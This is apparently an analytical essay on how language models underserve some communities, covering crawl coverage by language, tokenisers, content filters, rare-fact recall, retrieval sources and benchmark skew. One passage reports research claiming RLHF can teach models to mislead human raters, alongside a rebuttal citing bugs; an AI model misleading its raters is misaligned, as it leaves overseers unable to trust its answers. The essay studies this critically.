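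Ozturkcan gives the example of a student who searches for a health condition. The student used to get articles by doctors and medical associations, and now gets a short summary with no visible author. Ozturkcan argues that the platform takes on the authority that used to belong to identifiable experts, and that this can be wrong even if the summary is accurate and breaks no copyright law. She doesn't think the software has beliefs or intentions, and she holds the people who design and run it responsible.

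On her view, epistemic injustice reliably follows when three conditions hold together:

1. The answer doesn't prominently show its sources.
2. It takes readers' attention away from the people who wrote those sources.
3. The platform's ranking and revenue policies leave those writers no return for their work and no way to contest how the platform uses it.

She calls the harm to the writers testimonial injustice, but this doesn't fit Fricker's definition very well. The summary hides a famous professor as thoroughly as a village historian, and nobody has judged either through prejudice. She calls the harm to readers hermeneutical, but they lack information about sources, not a concept. Her case is stronger on unequal effects. Rural newsrooms and those serving minorities were already short of money, so losing the same share of readers may hurt them more than it hurts a national newspaper.

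The argument is explicitly conditional, and Ozturkcan doesn't estimate how often the conditions hold. Many generated answers include links, so whether a product counts as zero-click depends on how prominent the links have to be. The second condition depends on whether people follow the links.

### Use, trust and the last source consulted

People can use a source every day without trusting it much, and can still check a source they trust. Survey results on trust vary widely depending on who is surveyed. The broadest of these surveys, Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

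| Who answered | Share who trust the answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The public in 48 markets, 2026 | About 20% (6% in the UK) | Press Gazette |
| People who get news from chatbots, 2026 | 44% | The Decoder |
| People who had seen generated search answers, six countries, 2025 | 50% | Reuters Institute |
| People who use AI for factual questions, nine countries, 2026 | 75% | Simon |

The obvious explanation is that people who distrust chatbots don't use them much. More people trust the news in general (37%) than trust chatbots, so it would be wrong to say that the public gives chatbots a credibility excess. Regular users might, but a survey of trust can't measure whether the answers deserve that trust. People also use AI more for convenience than for reliability. In the nine-country survey, 64% said they used it because it was faster and easier, and only 21% because it was more reliable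 than other sources. So the first step of the argument requires only that people find chatbots convenient, not that they think highly of them.

Evidence on whether people check sources is weaker. In the 2025 survey, a third of those who saw generated search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In 2026, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often clicked through, with country figures ranging from 56% in South Korea to 26% in Denmark. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% regularly click. That seems to be a share of everyone surveyed, not just chatbot news users, since about 10% get news from chatbots each week and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

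These are all self-reports, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they are. Traffic figures avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. Google sent a third less search traffic to publishers worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*. Readers could be stopping at the generated answer, but they could also be searching less in the first place. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use search engines less.

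People may check a chatbot's answer without clicking its links. Many people in the 2025 survey said they verified answers about health and politics through traditional sources, which may have meant asking a doctor or opening a different site. Some answers also don't need checking. PPC Land reports that people who click through from a chatbot's news answer do so mainly to verify something or to find out about the publication.

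In the surveyed countries, wide use of chatbots is well established, and so is trust among the people who use them most. For a large minority, the generated answer is probably often the last source they consult, though the surveys don't show for which questions. This is enough to support the first step as worded, which requires many people, not most, but it doesn't establish that LLMs are the default knowledge interface for everyone.

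### People with fewer alternatives

An unreliable answer matters more to someone who has nowhere else to ask. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to export their complete histories. Health and wellness was the largest topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. The researchers describe people using ChatGPT as a first-line resource for health and schoolwork, in countries with far fewer doctors per person than rich ones, but they did not check whether its answers were right. Their participants were digitally literate, did paid tasks online and were two-thirds men, so they are unlikely to be the people with the fewest alternatives.

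Schoolwork shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Daepp and Slaughter classified 686,722 Copilot conversations from 227 countries and territories, and found that users in poorer countries tended to use the chatbot more for schooling (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per person). Leisure use was more common in richer countries. The difference in schooling may be because students in poorer countries have fewer tutors and libraries, or because the early users there were mostly students. The data can't separate the two explanations.

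Olaniyan, Martins and Al Maqrashi (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence and epistemic (in)justice*, interviewed five university students from the Global North and five from the Global South. The southern students often relied on generative AI because their institutions and infrastructure gave them few other options, and it helped them get at research behind paywalls. They also worried about whether its answers were reliable and fitted their context. The northern students found it convenient but could do without it, and were more critical of its limits.

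Ten interviews are too few to establish a difference between two halves of the world, but they do suggest why people can depend on a source they don't trust. A student may doubt a chatbot's answer and still use it because she can't afford the article that would settle the matter. Olaniyan and colleagues argue that such students have less freedom to decide whether to use the technology at all. Access to a chatbot may still be much better for them than no access, but advice to check the original source doesn't help them much.

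## Why does training leave a model knowing less about some communities?

A student who can't afford the original article depends heavily on what the model learned in training. For the model to learn a fact about her community, someone has to write it down and put the text online. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, has to find the page, and the developer's filters have to keep it. Enough other pages also have to repeat the fact. The fact can be lost at any of these stages. Crawlers couldn't find Setsuko's diary, because her family printed it but nobody put it online.

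### From speech to the web

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares how strong 7,613 languages are offline with how visible they are online. It measures offline strength by the number of first-language speakers and a scale of how reliably a language passes from one generation to the next. It measures online presence by counting web pages, Wikipedia articles, entries in language archives, and the datasets and models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that matter for training, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and far more text than that number would suggest.

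Many healthy languages have hardly any text online. "Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe" classifies 27% of languages, about 2,000, as "Invisible Giants", meaning that they are above the median in strength offline but below the median in presence online. The paper describes them as languages with millions of speakers, which must be wrong for most of them, because only a few hundred languages in the world have even a million.

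Khanna and Li attribute this to colonial history. The languages are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Indigenous regions of the Americas, and communities with strong oral traditions lose out because nobody has digitised what they know. They also object to the term "low-resource language", since it can make a lack of investment sound like a defect in the language. Their objection to the wording seems fair, but the geographical pattern alone can't separate the effects of colonial history from those of present-day income and internet access, which are low in many of the same places.

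*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on language technology for African languages, found only a weak correlation between how many people speak a language and how many papers study it. Amharic has 57 million speakers and 204 papers, while Twi has 9 million speakers and 105 papers. According to the survey, institutional support, available data and language policy matter more than the number of speakers. Paper counts are only an indirect measure of training text, but researchers often build the datasets that make a language usable for training.

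A community can also be well documented in a language that many of its members don't use at home. The Philippine web is mostly in English, so a model may learn a lot about Manila from training data that contains little Tagalog. That information will come from Filipinos who write in English and from foreigners.

### What a crawl contains

Many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares each language's share of pages in a 2026 crawl with its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. Dividing the share by the number of speakers gives a rough number of pages per speaker, shown here for some of the paper's 30 languages with English set at 100.

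| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (English = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 420 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 375 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 240 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 160 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 100 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 30 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 17 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 6 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.8 |
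| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.5 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share of the web crawl, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. English has by far the most text, but several small European languages have more per speaker.

Language-detection software probably undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, so Tamil's true share may be higher. This can't explain the figures for Kinyarwanda and Tagalog, which do use it. Detection errors also cause languages to lose data, because a mislabeled page can end up in the wrong language's dataset or in none. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), made with help from language communities, tests such software on web text in 109 languages.

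Other counts give different shares for English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, but OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB* argues that W3Techs' language figures are biased. A language's share of websites can also differ from its share of pages, and neither is the same as its share of a model's final training text.

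In Common Crawl's 2026 data, 29.70% of pages are on European web domains, 8.89% on Asian ones, 2.97% on South American ones and 0.61% on African ones, although Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. The real African share is probably higher, because about 45% of pages are on .com and .net addresses, which could belong to anyone. African domains had 0.48% of pages in 2020, so their share has grown slowly. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) describes an attempt to speed this up, in which 67 volunteers had supplied over 4,700 non-English addresses for the crawler to start from. These addresses can help the crawler find pages it has missed, but not knowledge that nobody has put online.

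The same imbalance appears in cleaner sources such as Wikipedia. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) counts 53 African languages among the 341 with an active Wikipedia. Those 53 together have under 5% of all articles, while German alone has 4.6%. Articles are unevenly spread among the African languages too, with Afrikaans having more than Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous African language. In South Asia, where people speak over 650 languages, *Bhaasha, Bhasa, Zaban* (2025) found that most resources are in a few languages, such as Hindi, Bengali and Telugu.

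Measuring training data by language can hide differences between places that share a language. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to trace documents in two large public training datasets, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, to their countries of origin. They could place about a quarter of the 30.9 billion documents. In both Arabic and English, the mix of topics differed between countries much more than chance would produce, including between Egypt and Morocco and between India and the United States.

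The results are more encouraging than the language shares in one respect. Every combination of the 19 world regions and 14 cultural topics had at least 50 documents. An earlier version of the analysis seemed to show that the Caribbean was missing entirely, but only because it included about a fiftieth of the English text. The analysis of the full text found documents about the region, mostly in English.

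But fifty documents is a very low threshold, and the amount of text differs between regions by a factor of more than 100. The gaps are much larger at a finer scale. The datasets contain 1.33 billion English documents from British web addresses and 546 Chichewa documents from Malawian ones. Sites with .com addresses may have more Chichewa, but it would take an enormous amount to narrow the gap much.

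### Translated pages and expensive tokens

Even these document counts can overstate what a model could learn about a community. Al Ghussin and colleagues studied nearly 6,000 combinations of language and place that had enough text. In 34% of them, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 cases all the text came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm (a site that publishes masses of text to attract clicks) full of machine translation.

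Suppose a content farm translates 10,000 English articles into Somali. The dataset gains 10,000 Somali documents, but nothing in them comes from what Somali speakers know. A model might become better at answering a Somali speaker's questions about influenza but no better at answering questions about Somali history. It may also learn the translation program's mistakes. Those 83 cases are extreme, and they don't show how much machine-translated text the other languages contain.

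Somali shows how little text there may be to train on. According to *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), Somali has about 25 million speakers, roughly as many as Dutch, and 966,000 documents in one large multilingual web collection. That is the most of any language in the Horn of Africa, but the text needed further cleaning before it was suitable for training.

Models also process some languages less efficiently. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers usually build the tokeniser from the same lopsided mixture of text, so common English words become single tokens, while a word in a rarer language may break into many small pieces. Burkert and colleagues measured tokens per character relative to English. Closely related European languages needed about 1.1 times as many. Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia,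 needed 3.4 times as many with Google's tokeniser, and the tokenisers from Mistral and NVIDIA used 10 to 13 times as many for the languages they handled least efficiently. The same Khmer text could need six times as many tokens with one company's tokeniser as with another's.

Splitting Khmer text into more tokens matters because developers measure training in tokens, companies charge by the token, and a model can process only a limited number at once. If a developer sets aside a fixed number of training tokens for Khmer, fewer Khmer documents fit when the tokeniser is inefficient. The comparison with English exaggerates the problem for some scripts, since one Chinese character carries more meaning than one Latin letter. The comparison between tokenisers on the same Khmer text doesn't have this weakness, and it suggests that companies could avoid much of the extra cost.

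### How losses multiply

Consider two communities that have each produced 1,000 documents about themselves. The survival rates below are invented.

| Stage | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Digitised | 600 (60% survive) | 100 (10% survive) |
| Crawled | 300 (50% survive) | 30 (30% survive) |
| Kept by filters | 120 (40% survive) | 6 (20% survive) |

Communities A and B wrote the same amount, but the model trains on 20 times as many documents from A as from B. A's documents are 6 times as likely to be digitised, 1.67 times as likely to be crawled once digitised, and twice as likely to pass the filter once crawled. These differences multiply (6 × 1.67 × 2 = 20). Someone who examined only the filter would see a twofold difference and might think it tolerable.

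In this example, if the filter kept 40% of B's pages as well, B would have 12 documents and the ratio would be 10 to 1. If instead B could digitise 60% of its documents and nothing else changed, it would have 36, and the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1. With these rates, scanning and recording would help much more than a fairer filter, although the filter is the part that an AI company controls.

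Now suppose that outsiders have written another 50 documents about B, and that these survive at A's rates because the outsiders publish on well-connected English-language sites. Six of them (12%) reach the model. Outsiders wrote less than 5% of everything about B, but they wrote half of the training documents about B. In the same way, the colonial gazetteer's version of the village in the earlier example could become as common in the training data as the villagers' own, without anyone preferring it.

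Researchers mostly don't know how much of a particular community's knowledge reaches a model's training data, because undigitised documents are hard to count and unwritten knowledge is even harder.

### What the filters remove

Training on an unfiltered crawl would make a model worse for everyone, but a filtering rule that works in one language may fail in another. For instance, a filter that discards pages with too few words would penalise a language that can express a whole phrase in one word. *DCAD-2000* (2025) found that average word counts vary so much between languages and datasets that fixed thresholds work poorly. FineWeb-2's developers tuned their thresholds separately for more than 1,000 languages, which takes a lot of time and computing.

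Filters meant to remove offensive content may also remove text about some communities. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that developers have used on training data. Two are word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual vocabulary (Shutterstock's list, which Google researchers used to clean the C4 dataset). The other two, DOLMA's classifier and HateBERT, are programs trained to recognise toxic or abusive text. The audit also covered three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use.

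Researchers took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, found sentences that mentioned people's gender or regional origin, and compared how often each system flagged different groups. These are their results for transgender people, cisgender (not transgender) people, and Central Americans.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
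| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| DOLMA classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Among the filters, only the sexual word list flagged transgender and Central American mentions unusually often, and Hatebase flagged each less often than its comparison group. All three guardrails did flag these mentions more often, even though the tools came from companies and researchers on different continents.

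The result for the word list is plausible because the list removes any text that contains a listed word, whatever the context. Stranisci and colleagues cite Dodge and colleagues, who found that such lists suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. Writing about transgender healthcare, for example, may require words that also appear on pornographic sites.

The percentages are hard to interpret. Stranisci and colleagues state that they calculated them from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to about 77%, so the calculation must include some unflagged sentences. The sentences also come only from documents in which a filter had already found something, so it would be wrong to conclude that the word list removes 77% of everything on the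 web about transgender people.

The Central American figure needs even more caution. The audit used 9,975 sentences for all 17 world regions, and Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many concerned Central America, though the rounding of the percentages implies at least about 450. More importantly, they don't report how many documents those sentences came from. If a few pornographic or spam sites repeated the name of a Central American country hundreds of times, the sexual word list and most guardrails would flag nearly all of those sentences. A rate of 99.3% looks more like the result of such repetition than of ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama. The confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they treat every sentence as independent, even if hundreds came from one page.

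To compare the systems with human judgement, the audit had two linguistics undergraduates read 500 of the sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. DOLMA's classifier flagged a sentence describing how clinicians examine a wart, but an annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts might need the information.

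This is decent evidence that the filters remove a lot of harmless text, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not their error rate across the web. The two annotators, both students, gave the same verdict 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect). They can't represent the range of people these filters affect, and the audit covered only English. It is also unclear how many current models depend on these four filters, since most developers don't disclose how they prepare their training data.

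### Why one mention is rarely enough

A page that passes the filters may still not give the model usable knowledge. Each passage changes the weights only slightly, and billions of other passages change the same weights in other ways. A fact that appears once may leave almost no trace, while one that appears hundreds of times in different wordings becomes easy to recall. Two 2023 studies, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, found that language models answered questions much more accurately when many documents mentioned the fact or when the subject was popular.

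If any given fact about either of the two invented communities appears in 5% of that community's surviving documents, a fact about A appears 6 times and a fact about B 0.3 times on average, so most facts about B don't appear at all. A model that needed about five appearances to learn a fact could answer the question about A but would have nothing to draw on for B. The 20-to-1 difference in documents would then determine whether the model knew the fact at all. Real models have no such sharp threshold, and the number of appearances they need depends on their size and on how distinctive the fact is.

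When a rare fact resembles a common one, the model may reproduce the common one instead, as Gemini and ChatGPT probably did with Setsuko's diary.

Developers may also train a model several times on sources they consider good, often including Wikipedia. This makes sense for accuracy, but it gives more weight to people and places that already have a Wikipedia article.

### When documents disagree

Often the model has training data about a community, but one account of an event is much more common in it than another. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test for this, ElephantBench. They began with web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected, because rare facts are easier to find there. An LLM searched for pairs of documents that gave incompatible answers to the same question. They kept a question only if a reputable independent source also supported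 each answer, and human reviewers then checked the questions they had kept.

The result was 1,094 questions with documented disagreements, based on 402 conflicts. Pan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models without access to search, and told them to give every answer they recalled if sources disagreed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, did best. It gave both answers 52.4% of the time, one of them 45.3%, and neither or a wrong one 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gave both about half the time.

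Pan and colleagues then counted how many documents in their web corpus supported each answer. They used a regression to estimate the effect of increasing one answer's support while holding the other's constant. The changes below are in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation in support, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| More documents supporting | Gives both answers | Gives only one | Gives neither, or a wrong one |
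|---|---|---|---|
| The more common answer | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The rarer answer | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Adding copies of the common answer to the training data makes a model more likely to be able to answer questions about the subject, but slightly less likely to give both answers. The model becomes much more likely to mention the disagreement when copies of the rarer answer are added, though these have almost no effect on whether it can answer at all. If the same is true of the village, another hundred pages that copy the gazetteer will help a model answer confidently about the market, but a few pages by the descendants could do more to get the model to mention the flood.

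These are correlations. The corpus is also only a stand-in for the training data, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most of the 32 models trained on. A rarer answer with many supporting documents may also be more interesting or more credible, and people may discuss the disagreement more often.

These questions are also very different from questions about a community's view of its own history, because many concern small factual discrepancies. Sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 or 27 August 1910, and the second is the date of her baptism. Sources also disagree on whether an Indian smartphone cost 4 or 7 US dollars, and whether a video game came out in Europe on 11 or 14 January 2011. Reports of a vote in New Zealand's parliament gave 78 or 80 votes in favour because the count was later corrected. A model that gives only the corrected count has arguably done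 nothing wrong.

A few items come closer to a conflict of testimony. After the assassination of Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister of Pakistan, one report attributed her death to a gunshot wound and another to a fractured skull. None of the 32 models gave both accounts. But both came from Pakistani officials through the press, so the question doesn't test whether models retain what less powerful people say. ElephantBench provides good evidence that rarer accounts are lost from parametric memory, but testing whether this happens more to the accounts of marginalised communities would require different questions.

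### What larger models have and haven't fixed

Larger models are much better at remembering rare facts. Pan and colleagues compared several sizes of Qwen3.5. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, gave no correct answer on 81% of questions, while the largest, with 397 billion, gave none on 8.5%. The share of questions on which the model gave both correct answers rose from under 2% for the smallest to 32% for the largest.

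But the share with only one answer also rose, from 17% to 59%. As the models grew, they mostly went from giving no account of a subject to giving only one.

Giving a model time to reason before it answers sometimes helps. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, but slightly lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In one case, a model that had mentioned two possible birth years for the abolitionist Frederick Douglass settled on the more common one after reasoning. Models also remember different things. For 81% of the questions, at least one of the 32 models gave both answers, so more can be learned from the web than any single model remembers.

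Progress on languages looks similar. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality closely tracks a language's share of the crawl, but that the disadvantage for low-resource languages has been shrinking with successive models. Even so, a model can translate well into Kinyarwanda without knowing what Rwandans have written or remembered.

The claim that language models can't learn rare facts is out of date, at least for facts that reputable websites also report. Such websites supported both answers to every ElephantBench question, but they might not support the facts in the six surviving documents about an invented community. A bigger model can make better use of those six documents, but it can't learn from the 994 that didn't reach the training data.

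## Why do tuning, retrieval and testing not close the gap?

After pretraining, developers can tune the model to give better answers, let it search the web, and test it to find where it fails. These steps help make up for what pretraining missed, but the raters, search indexes and test questions mostly favour the same places as the training data.

### What raters can notice

In a common form of tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and how highly the reward model scores it, which is the only one of the three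 that training acts on directly.

Suppose a rater in another country compares two answers about the hill village from the earlier example. The first is a confident paragraph about how a colonial officer founded it as a market. The second says that records are thin and that families may have moved there earlier to escape a flood. A villager would choose the second, but the rater can't tell which is right and may choose the first because it looks more complete. If many raters do this, the reward model will give higher scores to confident founding stories about other villages too.

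*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in rating data. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested how often annotators catch mistakes, using pairs of similar long answers with one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, planted in one answer of each pair. Leaving out ties, annotators picked the more accurate answer about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Natural mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found this for reward models, though it didn't test people.

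None of this work compared familiar places with unfamiliar ones, but raters probably do worse on places they know nothing about.

Wen and colleagues argued that RLHF can make models better at misleading raters. They tuned a small model using public votes on chatbot answers. Raters then approved its answers to reading-comprehension questions 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely improved. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the experiments. When they corrected one of the bugs, they found no support for the claim. They describe their contrary evidence as partial, so the question is still open. Even if RLHF doesn't make models better at misleading raters, raters still can't reward accuracy they can't check.

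The public votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) sampled 600 conversations from an older dataset linked to the site. English made up 76.3% of them, although English speakers are an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. Many Indians and Nigerians write to chatbots in English, so language is only a loose guide to where people live. But a reward model can't learn what a good answer in Hindi looks like from one conversation.

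It is less clear how much raters' backgrounds matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 550 raters chose similarly across demographic groups when judging how someone should act in a situation. Neither result is about facts, though. A Nigerian and a Canadian rater may agree on how a polite assistant should behave even if only the Nigerian notices a wrong date for a Nigerian census.

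Developers can also use models as raters, which is cheaper but doesn't obviously help. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that only 33 of the 650 papers it identified as mentioning models as judges used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. It warns that the models' ratings are less consistent in low-resource languages and that researchers trust them too much. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers about medical images were especially likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves. If the same is true of history, a model that learned the market story from a colonial gazetteer would probably rate it as correct.

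### What tuning can change

Tuning can do more to change how a model behaves when it doesn't know something. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.1% of them wrongly and declined to commit to an answer on 17.8%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, was wrong on only 21.7% and declined on 38.8%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 48.1% to 39.5%. The two models may differ in more than tuning, but the change looks like the result of abstaining more often. Most models that Chen and colleagues checked for overconfidence were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

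Tuning a model on a language doesn't seem to give it many facts about the place where people speak that language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested N-ATLaS, a small model that its developers had tuned on roughly 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. N-ATLaS correctly answered between 6% and 15% of questions about official Nigerian statistics, depending on the language. The paper didn't test the Llama model that N-ATLaS was made from, so we can't tell how much the tuning added.

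### How a chatbot chooses its sources

Unlike tuning, a web search can supply a fact that the model never learned. It typically works like this:

1. The chatbot decides whether to search or to answer from parametric memory.
2. It turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
3. A search engine compares the queries with its index, the collection of pages it has already crawled, and returns a ranked list.
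4. The model reads some of those pages, or extracts from them, and writes an answer.
5. The chatbot adds links, though a guardrail may still block the answer.

A search engine can't return a page that isn't in its index. A page by the village association may be indexed but rank below a tourist site that more people link to, and a query in English is unlikely to find it if the villagers wrote in their own language. The model can choose only from the results the search engine returns. The links in its answer are also an incomplete record of how it produced that answer. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) points out that a chatbot may retrieve pages it doesn't cite, or generate an answer first and add links afterwards.

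Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, measured how much of this imbalance comes from the search engine. They asked three search engines and four language models with web search about 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries. When a user in the country asked in the local language, 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The models' share was lower, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and by 11.6 for Perplexity's Sonar.

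So most of the foreign coverage was there before a language model was involved. Domestic shares were generally higher in countries with more registered websites, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% on every system. No share is obviously correct, because foreign reporters sometimes cover what the local press won't. All four models are now old, and at least two were small. The researchers could see only the pages that GPT-4o mini cited, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

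Kerche and colleagues also measured how often different answers drew on the same outlets. For questions in local languages, Grok used a wider range of outlets than the search engines did, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity used a narrower one.

On health questions, AI tools can cite far fewer sources in some languages than in others. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put three questions about mental health to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview in seven languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, and cited none in a third of its Twi answers. It also cited none in 23% of its Japanese answers, so a shortage of text in a language can't be the whole explanation. Perplexity cited about nine or ten sources in every language, which suggests that much depends on how a company designs its product.

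Only 11.3% of citations for the questions in Spanish were to sites with the national domain of a Spanish-speaking country. Many were to Spanish-language pages on US government sites. One question asked about crisis resources for suicidal thoughts, and a US helpline is of little use to someone in Bogotá. However, everyone who ran the tests was in the United States, so US sites were a sensible result. The domain count also misses Latin American sites with .com addresses.

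### Does searching make the answers better?

Web search helps with rare local facts, but less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same web-search system and repeated their test. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. They also compared the effect of searching with that of translating the questions into English.

| Question asked in | Score without search | Score with search |
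|---|---|---|
| Original language | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| English translation | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Translating the question into English helped almost as much as searching, and doing both gave no further improvement. This is odd, because Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Perhaps the models had learned some of the facts in other languages but recalled them better when asked in English.

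The low scores with search are more important here. Every question came with the web address of an authoritative source that a native speaker had found, so the information was online. Chen and colleagues blame both poor indexing of local sites and models' failure to use what the search returned, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. It also used only one search system, and current chatbots that search repeatedly might do much better.

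Giving a model more facts about a culture doesn't always make it write about that culture better. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) found that web search improved answers to multiple-choice questions about cultures, but human judges didn't find the model's writing more culturally aware. Search also made the model do worse on a test of avoiding stereotypes, possibly because the retrieved pages contained stereotypes.

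Afolabi and colleagues suggest that official statistics would suit retrieval well. Governments publish the figures, but mostly in tables inside PDF reports, which models seem to learn poorly in training. Searching those tables directly could work well, though Afolabi and colleagues haven't tested it.

### Whose facts the tests count

Developers are more likely to fix a gap if their tests reveal it. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a widely used test of 4,326 short questions, each with a single agreed answer. Zahra and colleagues examined all of them and found 362 (8.4%) about the Global South. Of these, 128 concerned Colombia, including 117 by a single contributor that asked when a municipality was founded. The other 234, or 5.4% of the test, covered the rest of the Global South.

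The audit also covered the web pages that question writers had cited as evidence. English Wikipedia supplied 39.6% of the links, other English-language sources 59.4%, and Wikipedias in other languages 1.0%. Nearly half of the links to Wikipedias in other languages were to Spanish articles about Colombian municipalities.

The rest of the audit is weaker. Zahra and colleagues used mostly automatic rules to score each question from 0 to 2 on six kinds of cultural narrowness, such as whether it assumes a single truth or excludes oral knowledge. They conclude that every SimpleQA question requires English-language sources, but they gave every question a 1 on that scale, which their rubric defines as "Primarily English; alternatives exist". Two people who scored a sample by hand agreed less than chance would predict on two of the six scales, even after discussing their differences. A question about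 the year a Pakistani politician became Speaker of the National Assembly also scored among the worst in the test, although questions like it would broaden the test's coverage.

Other tests share SimpleQA's imbalance. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviewed 30 popular tests and analysed the contents of 20. All but one of the 30 were only in English, and the exception was a translation of an English test. Of the 29 that involved human annotators, 17 gave no information about who they were. Where papers named a country, it was always in North America. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States accounted for 56% of the places named.

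Kraft and colleagues argue that such tests reward developers for serving a privileged few and so contribute to epistemic injustice. The incentive is plausible, but they didn't examine whether it changes the models. They also chose tests by their popularity in September 2024, which favours older tests.

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose 95% of a test's questions concern well-covered regions, where a model gets 90% right, and 5% concern other regions, where it gets 50% right. The model's overall score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%. If the two sets of questions counted equally, the score would be 70%.

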